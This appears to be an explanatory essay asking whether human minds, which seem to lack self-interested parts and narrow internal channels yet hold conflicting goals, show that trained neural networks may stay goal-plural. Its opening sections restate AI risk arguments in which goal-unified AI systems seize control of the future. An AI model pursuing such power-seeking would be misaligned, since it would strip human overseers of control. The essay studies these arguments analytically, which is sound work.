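# Individual human minds as an intermediate case between organizations and trained neural networks

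## Why are human minds compared with organizations and neural networks?

Companies, people and artificial neural networks can all do difficult things, and writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from one to another, partly to learn whether a capable system ends up with a single goal. Goal pluralism means having several goals that can conflict, with no fixed single ranking of outcomes to settle which gives way. For example, a person may want both a quiet life and a public career. (How to tell several goals from one complicated goal is a separate question.) Goal unification is the process by which a system with several goals comes to act on one consistent ranking of outcomes.

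Some people who warn about the dangers of AI predict that capable AI systems will come to pursue a single, consistent set of goals. They argue that a system with conflicting goals wastes effort, so there is some pressure on it to remove the conflict. Once it acts on one ranking of all outcomes, it has a reason to control anything that affects them. Skeptics answer that companies and states are capable too and have not unified in this way. Their opponents reply that organizations are a special case because their members look after themselves and communicate poorly. They say that a trained network (an artificial neural network whose connection strengths were set by an optimization procedure) has neither problem. The human mind is a bridge case, a system that shares some features with each of two others and so might show whether a conclusion about one applies to the other. A brain seems to have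 neither problem, yet people still want conflicting things.

### Grace's corporations argument

Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, made the comparison with organizations precise in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She starts from what she takes to be the basic case for existential risk from AI. According to this argument, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, and most such goals will probably lead to outcomes about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Systems with bad goals could take control of the future, quickly or by slowly accumulating power, so the future will probably be very bad.

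Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations also benefit from goal-directed behavior. A firm that aims only to maximize revenue might make money for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that clearly harm society. Nobody knows a procedure for giving a corporation a specific goal, and corporations do things far beyond any individual's ability. A couple of parts of the argument do not apply (corporations are not produced by machine learning), but Grace thinks it works without them. Hardly anyone expects corporations to end humanity, so an argument that implies they will, along with AI, proves too much.

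Grace meant this to expose a gap in the case for AI risk, not to show that AI is safe. She ends her essay still regarding existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome. She also anticipates the obvious objections that people make up corporations and can rein them in, or that corporations are not smart enough or not coherent enough. She answers that anyone who raises one of these objections has to add it to the original argument and show that it separates AI systems from corporations. Other people use the comparison to draw conclusions about corporations instead. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles describes people who already regard corporations as misaligned superintelligences, some of whom conclude that companies need much tighter control.

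Coherence is the one of Grace's three exits that concerns the number of goals. A strictly coherent agent always does what maximizes one utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), given its beliefs. Grace points out that exact maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so every real goal-directed thing falls somewhere on a spectrum that starts with the thermostat. Humans may not be very far along that spectrum, but she thinks they are close enough to maximizers "to be alarming".

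Grace also doubts that pressure towards coherence always produces it. Suppose an entity prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its other preferences imply that it should prefer pears to oranges, so it corrects the conflict by valuing the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but values bananas the same as oranges and oranges the same as pears. Grace suspects that such useless corrections are rarer than useful ones, but she does not claim to know.

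Skeptics draw more from her remark about corporations than it supports. She writes only that people do not assume corporations are coherent, which is not evidence that corporations have several goals. Research on organizations goes further. In *Content and process*, a 2023 review of work on conflict and decision making, Gaba and Joseph trace a potential for "pervasive and ongoing latent goal conflict" to differences in preferences, interests, information or knowledge among people and groups who depend on one another. Only some of these differences involve self-interest, so two departments with different information can pursue conflicting goals even if everyone in both is devoted to the firm.

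### The reply from two differences

Defenders of the unification prediction can accept all this and still say that we can learn little about AI from it, because organizations differ from trained networks in two ways.

Organizations contain self-interested parts, which gain or lose separately from the whole and act on that difference. A sales manager on commission, for example, may sign a contract that loses the company money. An employer can't make its staff care only about the firm. Training comes much closer to making a network's parts serve only the whole, because it adjusts all the connections to improve a single overall score.

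The other difference is internal bandwidth, or how much information the parts of a system can exchange in a given time. Members of an organization know much more than they can convey in meetings and memos, whereas the layers of a network pass long lists of numbers to one another at every step. One commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that in the extreme case, minds working in parallel without communicating would have to rely on chance differences in their decisions and on Schelling points, the choices people converge on without talking.

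Both defects, self-interest and narrow channels, affect what an organization believes as well as what it does. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) gives the example of a government in an international crisis, which has to merge assessments from intelligence, military and trade specialists while conflicting interests inside and outside bias the result. According to the same essay, individuals do better, because they adopt the beliefs that seem best to them and act with reasonable consistency over time. This makes it harder to use people as examples of pluralism. A defender of the reply could say that a person is like an organization without the self-interest and narrow channels, and that the result is fairly coherent. But "reasonable" consistency is compatible with a lot of conflict, and the bridge argument requires only that some of it persists.

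### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, offers an explanation of how people come to have conflicting goals. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates the mechanism with a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward signal in the brain. Credit assignment then determines which parts of the system should change, and how, in response to a good or bad result. In this case, it strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. The result is a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts and that past reward has strengthened.

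Shards can start out as simple as reflexes and become more complex. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around in search of it, and then to model where it might be, by which point its taste for juice has led to something like planning.

On this account, influences can easily conflict, because reward strengthens each one in the contexts where the reward arrived, and the process doesn't require comparing them all on one scale. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Pope about people who do not want an Oreo near them because they would then want to eat it. Pope answered that different contexts activate different shards. If such a person had one fixed value for eating Oreos and another for being fit, they could weigh the two once and leave the packet on the table. Hiding it makes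 sense if seeing an Oreo activates an otherwise dormant influence, and if the person, while thinking about health in general, wants to keep it dormant. Pope compares human values to "negotiated coalitions" and contrasts them with a single final end.

Filan pressed him on whether this lasts, since people also learn to assess their own thoughts, and those assessments combined with many simple influences might produce something close to a utility maximizer. Pope said he used to expect shards to make every trade that would benefit them all. He now thinks this would take too much computation, since it would mean predicting all the contexts a person will meet, weighting each influence by how often it will be active, and searching a space of possible inputs that is probably exponentially large. This is a reasonable argument against complete unification, though Pope offers no measurements to support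 it. It does little to show how unified a mind might become by settling only its most harmful conflicts.

The overview *Shard Theory* describes a research program on how the pattern of rewards relates to the values that reinforcement learners, both human and artificial, acquire. Pope treats the two together because brains and language models seem to learn similarly, mostly by predicting their input, with a smaller amount of learning from reward to steer the result. If he is right, a trained network might contain many context-dependent influences too.

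*Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local. If the brain spreads a value from one context to many, it does more to unify values than the Oreo example suggests.

### The bridge argument

The comparison also covers how the three kinds of system were shaped. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, treats the corporation as an evolved design and agrees with legal scholars that law constitutes it, beyond any private contract. Engineers optimize a whole neural network against one score, which nobody has done with a corporation. Brains are harder to classify because natural selection produced their learning machinery and a lifetime of experience then shaped much of the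 rest.

| | Organization | Human brain (claims still to be tested) | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested parts | Yes: members have pay and careers of their own | Claim: none | None, if the reply to Grace is right |
| Internal bandwidth | Low: speech, writing, meetings | Claim: high | High: layers exchange long lists of numbers |
| Process that shaped the system | Law, contract and the evolution of organizational forms, as Langlois describes | Claim: natural selection, then learning from prediction and reward | An optimization procedure that adjusts the connections to improve a score |
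| Observed goal pluralism | Yes: Gaba and Joseph describe a lasting potential for goal conflict | Claim: yes | Disputed |

The bridge argument runs through the middle column. Its premises are:

1. Organizations are capable and still have several goals that can conflict.
2. If organizations are plural only because of self-interested members and narrow communication, their example gives no reason to expect pluralism in a system without those defects.
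3. A human brain has no self-interested parts.
4. The parts of a brain exchange information far more freely than the members of an organization do.
5. People nevertheless have several goals that can conflict and that no fixed single ranking settles.

People draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises:

- C1: self-interested parts are not necessary for goal pluralism in general.
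- C2: organizations would stay plural without self-interested members.
- C3: trained networks will stay plural as they grow more capable.

C1 follows from premises 3 and 5 alone, since one counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. Premise 4 extends the result to narrow communication. If premise 3 or premise 5 is false, the human case no longer supports C1.

C2 does not follow from C1, because one effect can have several sufficient causes. A car with a good battery and an empty tank will not start, so a flat battery is not necessary for a breakdown. But if another car has a flat battery, its owner cannot infer from this whether a new battery would fix it, because its tank may also be empty.

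The same point can be put in symbols. Let G stand for goal pluralism, S for self-interested parts, and X for whatever keeps a brain plural, perhaps learning that depends on context. Suppose that G occurs exactly when S or X is present:

$$G = S \lor X$$

A human brain is plural without self-interest among its parts, so a system can be plural without self-interest. But if organizations rely on self-interest and lack the mechanism that keeps a brain plural, removing self-interest would also remove their pluralism. Facts about brains therefore can't show that organizations would stay plural without self-interest. That would require evidence that the brain's mechanism also operates in organizations, and strongly enough to keep them plural by itself.

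Human minds refute the reply to Grace if it means that nothing can be plural without self-interested parts. But the reply may mean only that self-interest and poor communication happen to keep organizations plural, and human minds don't refute that because it is a claim about organizations.

C3 does not follow from C2 either. Let N stand for narrow communication, and suppose that pluralism occurs exactly when S or N is present. An organization of perfectly devoted members would then stay plural, because they would still have to talk to one another through narrow channels, and C2 would be true. A trained network with neither S nor N would have one goal, and C3 would be false. (On this supposition a brain with neither would have one goal as well, so anyone who accepts premises 3 to 5 must reject it. But then it is the human case that does the work, and C2 contributes nothing.)

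C3 is also a prediction about a trend. A network might have several goals at one level of ability and fewer at the next. Grace makes the related point that any pressure towards coherence has finite strength, and that how fast it changes a given system is an empirical question. In a 2023 survey, people ranked minds, machines and organizations by intelligence and by coherence. Those rankings are relevant to the direction of the trend, but C2 is not.

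The human case bears directly on neural networks. If premises 3 to 5 hold, lacking self-interested parts and communicating freely are not enough to unify a system, which removes the main reason the reply to Grace gives for expecting networks to unify. That alone is not a reason to expect pluralism, but shard theory would supply one if networks learn from reward much as people do. Even then, Pope's explanation for why shards do not merge is that merging takes too much computation, and a more capable network may well have more computation available for it. Such a network may also have more influences and contexts to reconcile, so it is unclear whether the computation available would grow faster than the computation needed.

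## In what sense does a person have several goals?

The bridge argument depends on people having goals that can conflict, with no single fixed ranking that settles the conflicts. Many economists would instead say that someone who wants both a quiet life and a public career has one complicated utility function, with terms for quiet, success and everything else that matters to them. On this view, the choice feels hard because the terms for quiet and success favor different options, but one option still has the higher total. If this is right, a person is a maximizer with complicated preferences, and human minds give no support to the idea that a capable system can keep several goals without such a ranking.

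The objection is empty unless there are limits on what can count as an outcome. For any life, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of things the person did and 0 to every other possible life. A smoker who quits every morning and relapses every evening maximizes that function. Every company and state also maximizes a function of this kind, so by this standard nothing has several goals. The objection makes a claim about people only if the same outcome can occur more than once, so that a preference shown on Monday rules out some choices on Tuesday.

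### Four kinds of plurality

A person may simply trade many things off at fixed rates. Suppose $V_1$ measures how quiet a life is and $V_2$ how successful it is, and the person always maximizes

$$U = w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2$$

with weights that never change. This is not goal pluralism, because $U$ ranks every outcome and settles every conflict between quiet and success. Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, point out that assigning weights to two values already puts them on one scale. They find the same problem in theories that add an overseer. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, for example, gave each person a separate decision-maker for each period of life and a higher one whose utility depends on theirs. The higher one has the last word, so the person again has a single ranking, one level up.

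Preferences can also depend on the state of the body. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risks. Much of this is compatible with a single ranking of outcomes, since eating soup while hungry and eating soup while full are different outcomes, and a person can consistently prefer the first. But suppose a man who has just had lunch decides not to eat cake at a party that evening, knowing that he will be hungry by then. At the party, as hungry as he expected, he wants the cake. He has ranked the same outcome, eating cake at the party while hungry, in two incompatible ways. State-dependent preferences count as goal pluralism only when a person ranks the same outcome differently in different states.

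Some preferences are incomplete: a person may regard neither of two options as better, without regarding them as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son. Obeying would show submission to God and disobeying would save Isaac's life, and Broome assumes that nobody can weigh such different values determinately against each other. The usual way to tell incompleteness from a tie, as Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, notes, is the small improvement argument. If a quiet post and a public career were exactly equal in someone's eyes, an extra hundred dollars a year for the quiet post would tip the balance. If it doesn't, the two were not equal. (The argument is not airtight, because a hundred dollars would also fail to move a person who thinks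 that one option is better but can't tell which.)

Incomplete preferences count as goal pluralism when a person leaves two options unranked because different goals favor different ones. This need not make their behavior inconsistent, because they could refuse every exchange that makes things worse by any of their goals. *Why Subagents?* therefore represents such preferences as a committee that requires unanimity. But incomplete preferences can still lead to a bad outcome over a series of choices. If Abraham sets out and then turns back at the foot of the mountain, he has neither obeyed God nor spared his son the journey, although at each step he picked an option that was no worse than the other.

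The simplest case is a person who prefers A to B on some occasions and B to A on others, and acts on both preferences, even though the options and what the person knows stay the same. This is goal pluralism if different goals led to the different choices, but not if one choice was a mistake, such as pressing the wrong button. It can be hard to tell which happened from the choices alone.

### The revealed-preference test

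Economists can test whether a single utility function could explain a set of choices using only prices and purchases. If a person buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they must like the first at least as much as the second. If the second bundle was cheaper, they must like the first more, because otherwise they would have been better off buying the second and spending the leftover money on something extra.

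Let $p_i$ be the prices on occasion $i$ and $x_i$ the bundle that the person bought. The purchase directly reveals a preference for $x_i$ over $x_j$ if

$$p_i \cdot x_i \geq p_i \cdot x_j$$

A direct preference for a first bundle over a second, and for the second over a third, also reveals a preference for the first over the third. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference, if the choices reveal a preference for $x_i$ over $x_j$, directly or through a chain of such preferences, then the person must not have bought $x_j$ when $x_i$ was strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function could have produced them, provided the person always wants more of something.

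Suppose a person has 10 to spend on each of two occasions. At prices (2,1), the person buys (4,2), meaning four units of the first good and two of the second. At prices (1,2), the person buys (2,4). Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 8, so the purchase revealed a strict preference for the bundle bought. No single utility function can rank each bundle above the other. The choices are also wasteful if the goods can be stored, because the person could have bought (3,4) and then (4,3) for the same money, and had seven units of each good instead of six.

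Afriat also proposed an index of how serious the violations are. It ignores a revealed preference unless the rejected bundle would have cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the person spent:

$$e\,(p_i \cdot x_i) \geq p_i \cdot x_j$$

The index is the largest $e$ at which the choices satisfy the axiom. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10. At $e = 0.9$ the reduced budget is 9, so both rejected bundles are still strictly cheaper and the contradiction remains. At $e = 0.8$ each costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8. Perfectly consistent choices, which could all come from maximizing one fixed utility function, have an index of 1.

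A person with two goals can easily score 1. Suppose someone buys food both for themselves (the first good) and for a sick neighbor (the second), and maximizes

$$U = \log x_1 + \log x_2$$

This person always spends half the budget on each good, which means buying (2.5,5) at the first prices and (5,2.5) at the second. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 12.5, so the purchases reveal no preference between the two. More generally, whenever someone who maximizes a fixed $U$ buys $x$ over a cheaper $y$, $U(x)$ must be greater than $U(y)$. A circle of such choices would require $U(x)$ to be greater than itself. This is true however many goals went into $U$, so the test can detect conflict in choices but can't count goals.

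The same two goals can produce the failing choices if their weights change. With a weight of 0.8 on their own food and 0.2 on the neighbor's, the person spends 80 percent of the budget on their own food and buys (4,2) at the first prices. With the weights swapped, the person buys (2,4) at the second prices. An observer who knew what caused the swap (perhaps hunger) could fit both choices with one function that takes the cause as an input.

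The test can also miss a change of weights. If the swap had happened in the opposite order, the person would have bought (1,8) and then (8,1). Each bundle would have cost 17 at the prices of the other purchase, so the person would have scored a perfect 1. The test can therefore miss plural goals, and a violation only suggests them.

### Consistency among Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the test to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices. For each choice, the screen showed a line of possible ways to divide points between two accounts, and the slope of the line set how many points they gave up in one account for each extra point in the other. Only one of the two accounts, each equally likely, would pay out. At the end, the computer picked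 one of the 25 rounds at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point earned in it.

The average index was 0.881, so participants' budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average before the contradictions disappeared. In an earlier laboratory experiment by some of the same researchers, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices each and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

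People can get a high score while making bad choices. A few of the Dutch participants (29) put nearly all their points into the same account every time, even when the other was cheaper and just as likely to pay. Their choices were perfectly consistent but plainly mistaken. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733.

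The experiment is weak evidence about goal pluralism, because both accounts paid out the same thing. A participant could be torn between caution and greed, since an equal split is safe and the cheaper account offers a larger prize, but the task involved almost no loyalty, health or ambition. Choi and colleagues list several other ways to fail: people miscalculate, click on the wrong point, follow a rule of thumb or respond to how a problem looks. They also allow for an unobserved factor that changes the person's preferences from one round to the next. This explanation is the closest to goal pluralism, but the scores give no way to distinguish it from the others.

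The correlates of consistency suggest that skill explains much of the variation in it. The journal version of *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports that a standard deviation increase in consistency is associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. The main estimate, 18 percent, comes from 517 households in which the person tested was the one most involved in the household's finances. It controls for income, education and other factors, and further controls change it little. Scores were also higher among younger, richer and better educated participants. Choi and colleagues interpret the consistency score as a measure of decision-making ability that also matters outside the laboratory. But the data can't rule out that managing more money makes people better at tasks like this one.

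If they are right, some of the inconsistency in human choices is just error, which occurs even when little besides money is at stake. Treating every inconsistent choice as a sign of conflicting goals would then overstate how many conflicting goals people have.

### Preferences that reverse over time

Reversals over time are better evidence, because a person can face the same options twice. Kanwal and Tran describe how people often plan to wait for the later of two rewards while both are far off, then switch to the immediate one as the moment of choice approaches. This can happen even when neither the rewards nor the person's information has changed.

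In a common model called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the value of every reward that is not immediate by a fraction $\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, and the person can have either a reward worth 10 on day 30 or a reward worth 15 on day 31. On day 0, the two are worth 6 and 9, so the person plans to wait. On day 30, the first reward is immediate and worth its full 10, while the second is still worth 9, so the person takes the first. Discounting at a constant rate would never produce this switch, because each day's delay would reduce a reward's value by the same proportion, and the person would prefer the same reward on day 30 as on day 0.

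The person ranks the two dated rewards one way on day 0 and the opposite way on day 30, so no fixed ranking of outcomes covers both days. A defender of the single utility function could answer that the person follows one rule throughout, since $\beta$ never changes, but that rule ranks rewards by their distance from the present, so the ranking can change as time passes. This counts as goal pluralism, and the psychologist George Ainslie describes such preferences as competing interests within a person. This pluralism is limited, though, because someone who cared only about money could have it.

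To demonstrate a reversal cleanly, an experimenter has to offer the same person the same dated rewards twice, first well in advance and again when the earlier one is due. Asking on one day about both "today or tomorrow" and "in 30 days or in 31" isn't enough, because someone who is short of cash today but expects to be paid next week could answer the two questions differently and stick to both answers. The experimenter also has to rule out news, such as an unexpected bill, and doubts about whether the later reward will arrive. Kanwal and Tran summarize a large literature and did not run such a test themselves. They also argue for an approach to AI that starts from changing preferences, so their review is not neutral.

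### How often desires conflict

Laboratory tasks can't show how much conflict there is in ordinary life. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave beepers to 205 adults for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. They recorded how strong each desire was, how much it conflicted with the person's other goals, whether the person tried to resist it and whether they acted on it.

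According to *Yielding to temptation*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, people in the study felt some desire for about half of their waking time, and about a third of those desires conflicted with another goal. Some types of desire caused more conflict than others. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) gives average conflict ratings of 1.69 for wanting to sleep, 0.84 for wanting to eat and 0.37 for wanting a non-alcoholic drink. People tried to resist 61 percent of their desires to sleep and 44 percent of their desires to eat. When they resisted, they still gave in 15 percent of the time for sleep and 22 percent of the time for food. According to a British Psychological Society digest, conflict was also more common at work than anywhere else, which fits the high rating for sleep.

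These reports establish that people often feel conflict, but a person with a single utility function could have given most of them. Hofmann and colleagues define conflict as the perception that there is some reason not to act on a desire, and one of their examples is wanting a nap during a tedious meeting. Someone who always values a job far above a nap has a reason not to take the nap and would truthfully report a conflict, even though one fixed ranking settles the choice. Failures of resistance are harder to explain with a single utility function. A person who tries not to eat something and then eats it has worked both for and against the same outcome, and a maximizer would not have made the effort to resist. But the cause might be poor control over a habit rather than a second goal.

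*Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) disputes the common view that people with a lot of self-control are unusually good at resisting temptation. It draws partly on the beeper study, in which such people reported fewer conflicts between their desires and goals but were not necessarily better at resisting a desire in the moment. Hofmann and colleagues had considered this possibility in advance, because an earlier review of many studies had suggested that self-control works mainly through habits that keep temptation away.

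A low rate of reported conflict therefore doesn't show that a person's goals agree. Someone who never keeps biscuits in the house will rarely report a struggle over biscuits, but only because they have acted on one goal in a way that makes the other seldom come up. So the figure of a third could understate how many of people's goals are incompatible. It could also overstate how many lack a settled ranking, because the definition of conflict is broad.

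### Does inner conflict show that a person has parts?

Plato drew a bolder conclusion from inner conflict, that the soul has parts. In the *Republic* he argues that the same thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. But a thirsty man can want to drink and refuse to at the same time. Plato infers that the man must contain at least two things, one that urges him to drink and one that holds him back. He eventually distinguishes three parts, usually translated as reason, spirit and appetite. He separates spirit from appetite partly through the story of Leontius, who passes some corpses, longs to look at them and is disgusted with himself. Leontius finally gives in and shouts at his own eyes, "look, you wretches". Because his anger is aimed at his appetite, Plato concludes that the anger can't be part of the appetite. Plato also matches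 the three parts to three classes of citizens in a city, so the comparison of minds with organizations is very old.

The argument relies on treating two different things as opposites. Let $W(p)$ mean that a person wants $p$. It is contradictory to say of one thing that it both wants and does not want to drink:

$$W(p) \land \neg W(p)$$

What we find in the thirsty man is that he wants to drink and also wants not to:

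$$W(p) \land W(\neg p)$$

Inner conflict is uncomfortable, but it requires only competing desires in a single agent, just as two ropes can pull one cart in opposite directions.

In *You are both one self and many selves*, Roelofs reaches a compromise by separating two ideas of the self. A self can be a persona, something like a personality or a set of commitments that emerges from mental processes, or it can be the substrate that makes those processes possible. Roelofs thinks a person can have several conflicting personas but only one substrate. The bridge argument does not depend on several personas, because it requires a person to have several goals but not several selves.

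Rational choice theory offers a more modern reason to compare a divided person with a group. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questions the common assumption that the theory is much simpler for one person than for many. A group runs into trouble because its members rank the options differently, but a person who judges options by several criteria is in a similar position. Suppose someone ranks three jobs by pay as A, B, C, by interest as B, C, A, and by location as C, A, B. If they compare jobs two at a time and take whichever wins on more criteria, they will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Kenneth Arrow proved, in a famous result about voting, that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions at once, among them that no single ranking always prevails. Vienneau (2009) uses an example with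 the same circular pattern as the jobs to show that Arrow's impossibility theorem can apply to one individual.

Individuals may be able to avoid Arrow's problem by comparing the sizes of gains and losses, which his framework does not allow for groups. His theorem uses only the order in which each voter ranks the options, whereas a person might judge that a large gain in pay outweighs slightly less interesting work. If so, they can weight the criteria and add up the results, and their preferences will never be circular. But this requires the fixed weights of a single utility function. A person avoids the problems of collective choice to the extent that their goals share a scale, and defenders of human goal pluralism doubt that they do.

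As Musialik and Musialik explain it, Kavka proposes that choices sometimes result from a game between subagents, parts of a person that can usefully be described as pursuing goals of their own. Each subagent ranks outcomes by its own criterion and tries to do as well as it can by that criterion. What the person does depends on the rules of the game as well as on these rankings. Musialik and Musialik think this solves a problem that earlier theories could not, because the players in a game don't need a common scale.

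One of Kavka's examples is an internal prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one subagent aims at work and another at rest, and each can either demand the whole of Saturday or settle for half. If both settle, the person works in the morning and rests in the afternoon, which is worth 3 to each. If only one demands the whole day, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both demand it, the person spends the day at a desk getting nothing done, which is worth 2 to each. Each subagent does better by demanding the whole day whatever the other does, so the person wastes Saturday. Any utility function that increases with both work and rest ranks the divided day above the wasted one. If a person regularly wasted Saturdays like this, knowing the better option was available, it would be very hard to describe them as trading off the two goals at a fixed rate.

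It is less clear that such games take place inside people. Moreh (1993) commented on this point in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?*, a response to Kavka's article, and Kavka (1993) defended the idea in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*. Musialik and Musialik are sympathetic but complain that a theorist who can make up the payoffs can explain almost anything, so they want an account of where the payoffs come from. Wasted Saturdays also have more ordinary explanations, such as fatigue or a bad guess about how long the work would take.

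Kavka's proposal would strongly support the bridge argument's premise that people have several goals with no ranking to settle conflicts between them. But the argument also requires that a brain have no self-interested parts, and subagents that each hold out for their own share look a lot like such parts. Competing desires in one agent, incomplete preferences and reversals over time support the premise about goals without this problem, since none of them requires a part of the person that gains when the rest loses.

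## Is it true that a brain has no self-interested parts and communicates freely within itself?

If some part of a brain gains when the person loses, or if the brain's parts can barely communicate, people might have conflicting goals for the same reasons that companies do. We would then learn little about trained networks from the human case.

### Separate payoffs and mere influence

Most employees are self-interested parts of a firm, because they have their own salary, reputation and free time, which they can keep even if the firm goes bankrupt.

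Something can look self-interested without having anything to gain. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood may avoid dogs for thirty years and so never meet the friendly dogs that would weaken the fear. The fear persists, but it gains nothing by persisting. A manager who fights to keep a useless department may be both preserving their influence and gaining from it, since their influence and salary depend on each other.

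To refute the premise, one would have to find a part of the brain that receives something the person doesn't, and that acts differently because of it. Finding parts that compete or are hard to dislodge isn't enough.

### Do neurons compete at the person's expense?

*Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, an online discussion, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we think of neurons as "micro-agents" and ask what they get out of their work. He starts from the brain's ability to reorganize itself. When the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed a monkey's fingers together, the areas of cortex that represented the separate fingers shrank, and they returned to roughly their old size after he removed the stitches. Dennett asks why neurons are so ready to take on new work. He answers that an idle neuron stops getting neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond),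 then loses its receptors for them, and eventually dies.

Neurons literally compete during development. A growing nervous system produces more neurons than it keeps. Many of them depend on survival factors, proteins that their targets release in limited amounts. A neuron that gets too little of them dies, so the survival of one neuron can cause the death of another.

This gives neurons separate fates, but the person benefits from the competition because it matches the supply of neurons to the muscles and other targets that need them. One commenter in the discussion compares the process to load balancing in a computer. Programmers use a data structure called a red-black tree, for example, whose branches stay roughly even in length. The program achieves this by applying local rules that don't involve branch length, though from outside the tree seems to aim at balance. Another commenter objects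 that nothing in Dennett's passage suggests that neurons act in their own interest to the person's detriment.

Others in the discussion are less sure. One points out that bacteria eat the better of two nutrients first, and that neurons are more complicated than bacteria. But a neuron could have a goal in this limited sense without being self-interested, since its goal might never conflict with the person's. A better objection is that selection might operate within a single lifetime. If neurons vary and many die early, the survivors might be the ones whose activity helps them survive. A commenter who accepts this reasoning thinks too little of this selection happens to explain much, except perhaps some brain cancers.

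Evolution also gives a general reason to doubt that ordinary neurons exploit the person. All the cells in a body descend from one fertilized egg, so they carry almost the same genes. Because mature neurons don't divide, a neuron that outlasts its neighbors leaves no descendants. Its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so natural selection should favor neurons that die when the body is better off without them. Tumor cells, by contrast, multiply while the person gets sick.

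### Genes from two parents

Genes are a more serious candidate for self-interested parts. The biologist David Haig has argued that the copies a person inherits from their mother and father can have different evolutionary interests, and that this could produce conflict within one mind. Both copies of most genes are active, but for a small number, called imprinted genes, cells use only the copy from one particular parent.

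To see how the interests can differ, suppose a child can give some food to a younger half-sibling who has the same mother and a different father. Giving it up costs the child $c$ and benefits the half-sibling by $b$, both measured in expected offspring. Natural selection favors a gene copy that causes the sacrifice if

$$r\,b > c$$

where $r$ is the chance that the half-sibling inherited the same copy. For the copy from the mother, $r$ is one half. For the copy from the father it is zero, if the two fathers are unrelated. When $b$ is 5 and $c$ is 2, selection favors generosity in a gene that acts only when it comes from the mother, and selfishness in a gene that acts only when it comes from the father.

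The same reasoning predicts a conflict over how much a child should take from its mother, because what she spends on this child she can't spend on another, who may have a different father. Some evidence fits. In mice, a gene that promotes growth in the womb is active only in the father's copy, while a gene that counteracts it is active only in the mother's. In humans, babies with Prader–Willi syndrome lack the activity of certain genes that normally work only when they come from the father, and these babies suckle weakly. (Later in childhood they develop an enormous appetite, which fits the theory less easily.)

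A copy of an imprinted gene from one parent can spread at the expense of a copy from the other. This conflict affects the brain only indirectly, through past selection on what each gene does. No process in a living brain tracks how well the father's genes are spreading, but one genetic influence might strengthen a desire that another weakens. If Haig is right, the premise that a brain has no self-interested parts is, strictly speaking, false. Trained networks have nothing similar, so human conflicts with this origin should not be used as evidence about them.

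Imprinted genes probably cause little of people's inner conflict. Biologists have confirmed imprinting in only about a hundred of some 20,000 human genes. The theory also concerns relatives, so it predicts conflict over suckling, growth or generosity to kin, but predicts little about whether someone should prefer a quiet life to a public career. The bridge argument requires only that some conflicts arise without self-interested parts. For instance, hunger and thirst can conflict when an animal can't eat and drink at the same time, and it is hard to see how genes from either parent would gain if the animal died of dehydration.

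### Ainslie's interests

George Ainslie's theory of competing interests starts from preferences that reverse as a reward approaches. In *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, Foxall (2016) describes resolving at breakfast to spend the evening reading or writing, then watching television instead. On Ainslie's account, a long-term interest in work and a short-term interest in easy amusement compete to control what he does.

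Ainslie explains the reversal by the shape of the curve along which people discount delayed rewards. A reward of size $A$ after a delay $D$ has a present value of

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and slowly after that, so this hyperbolic curve produces reversals much as the quasi-hyperbolic one does.

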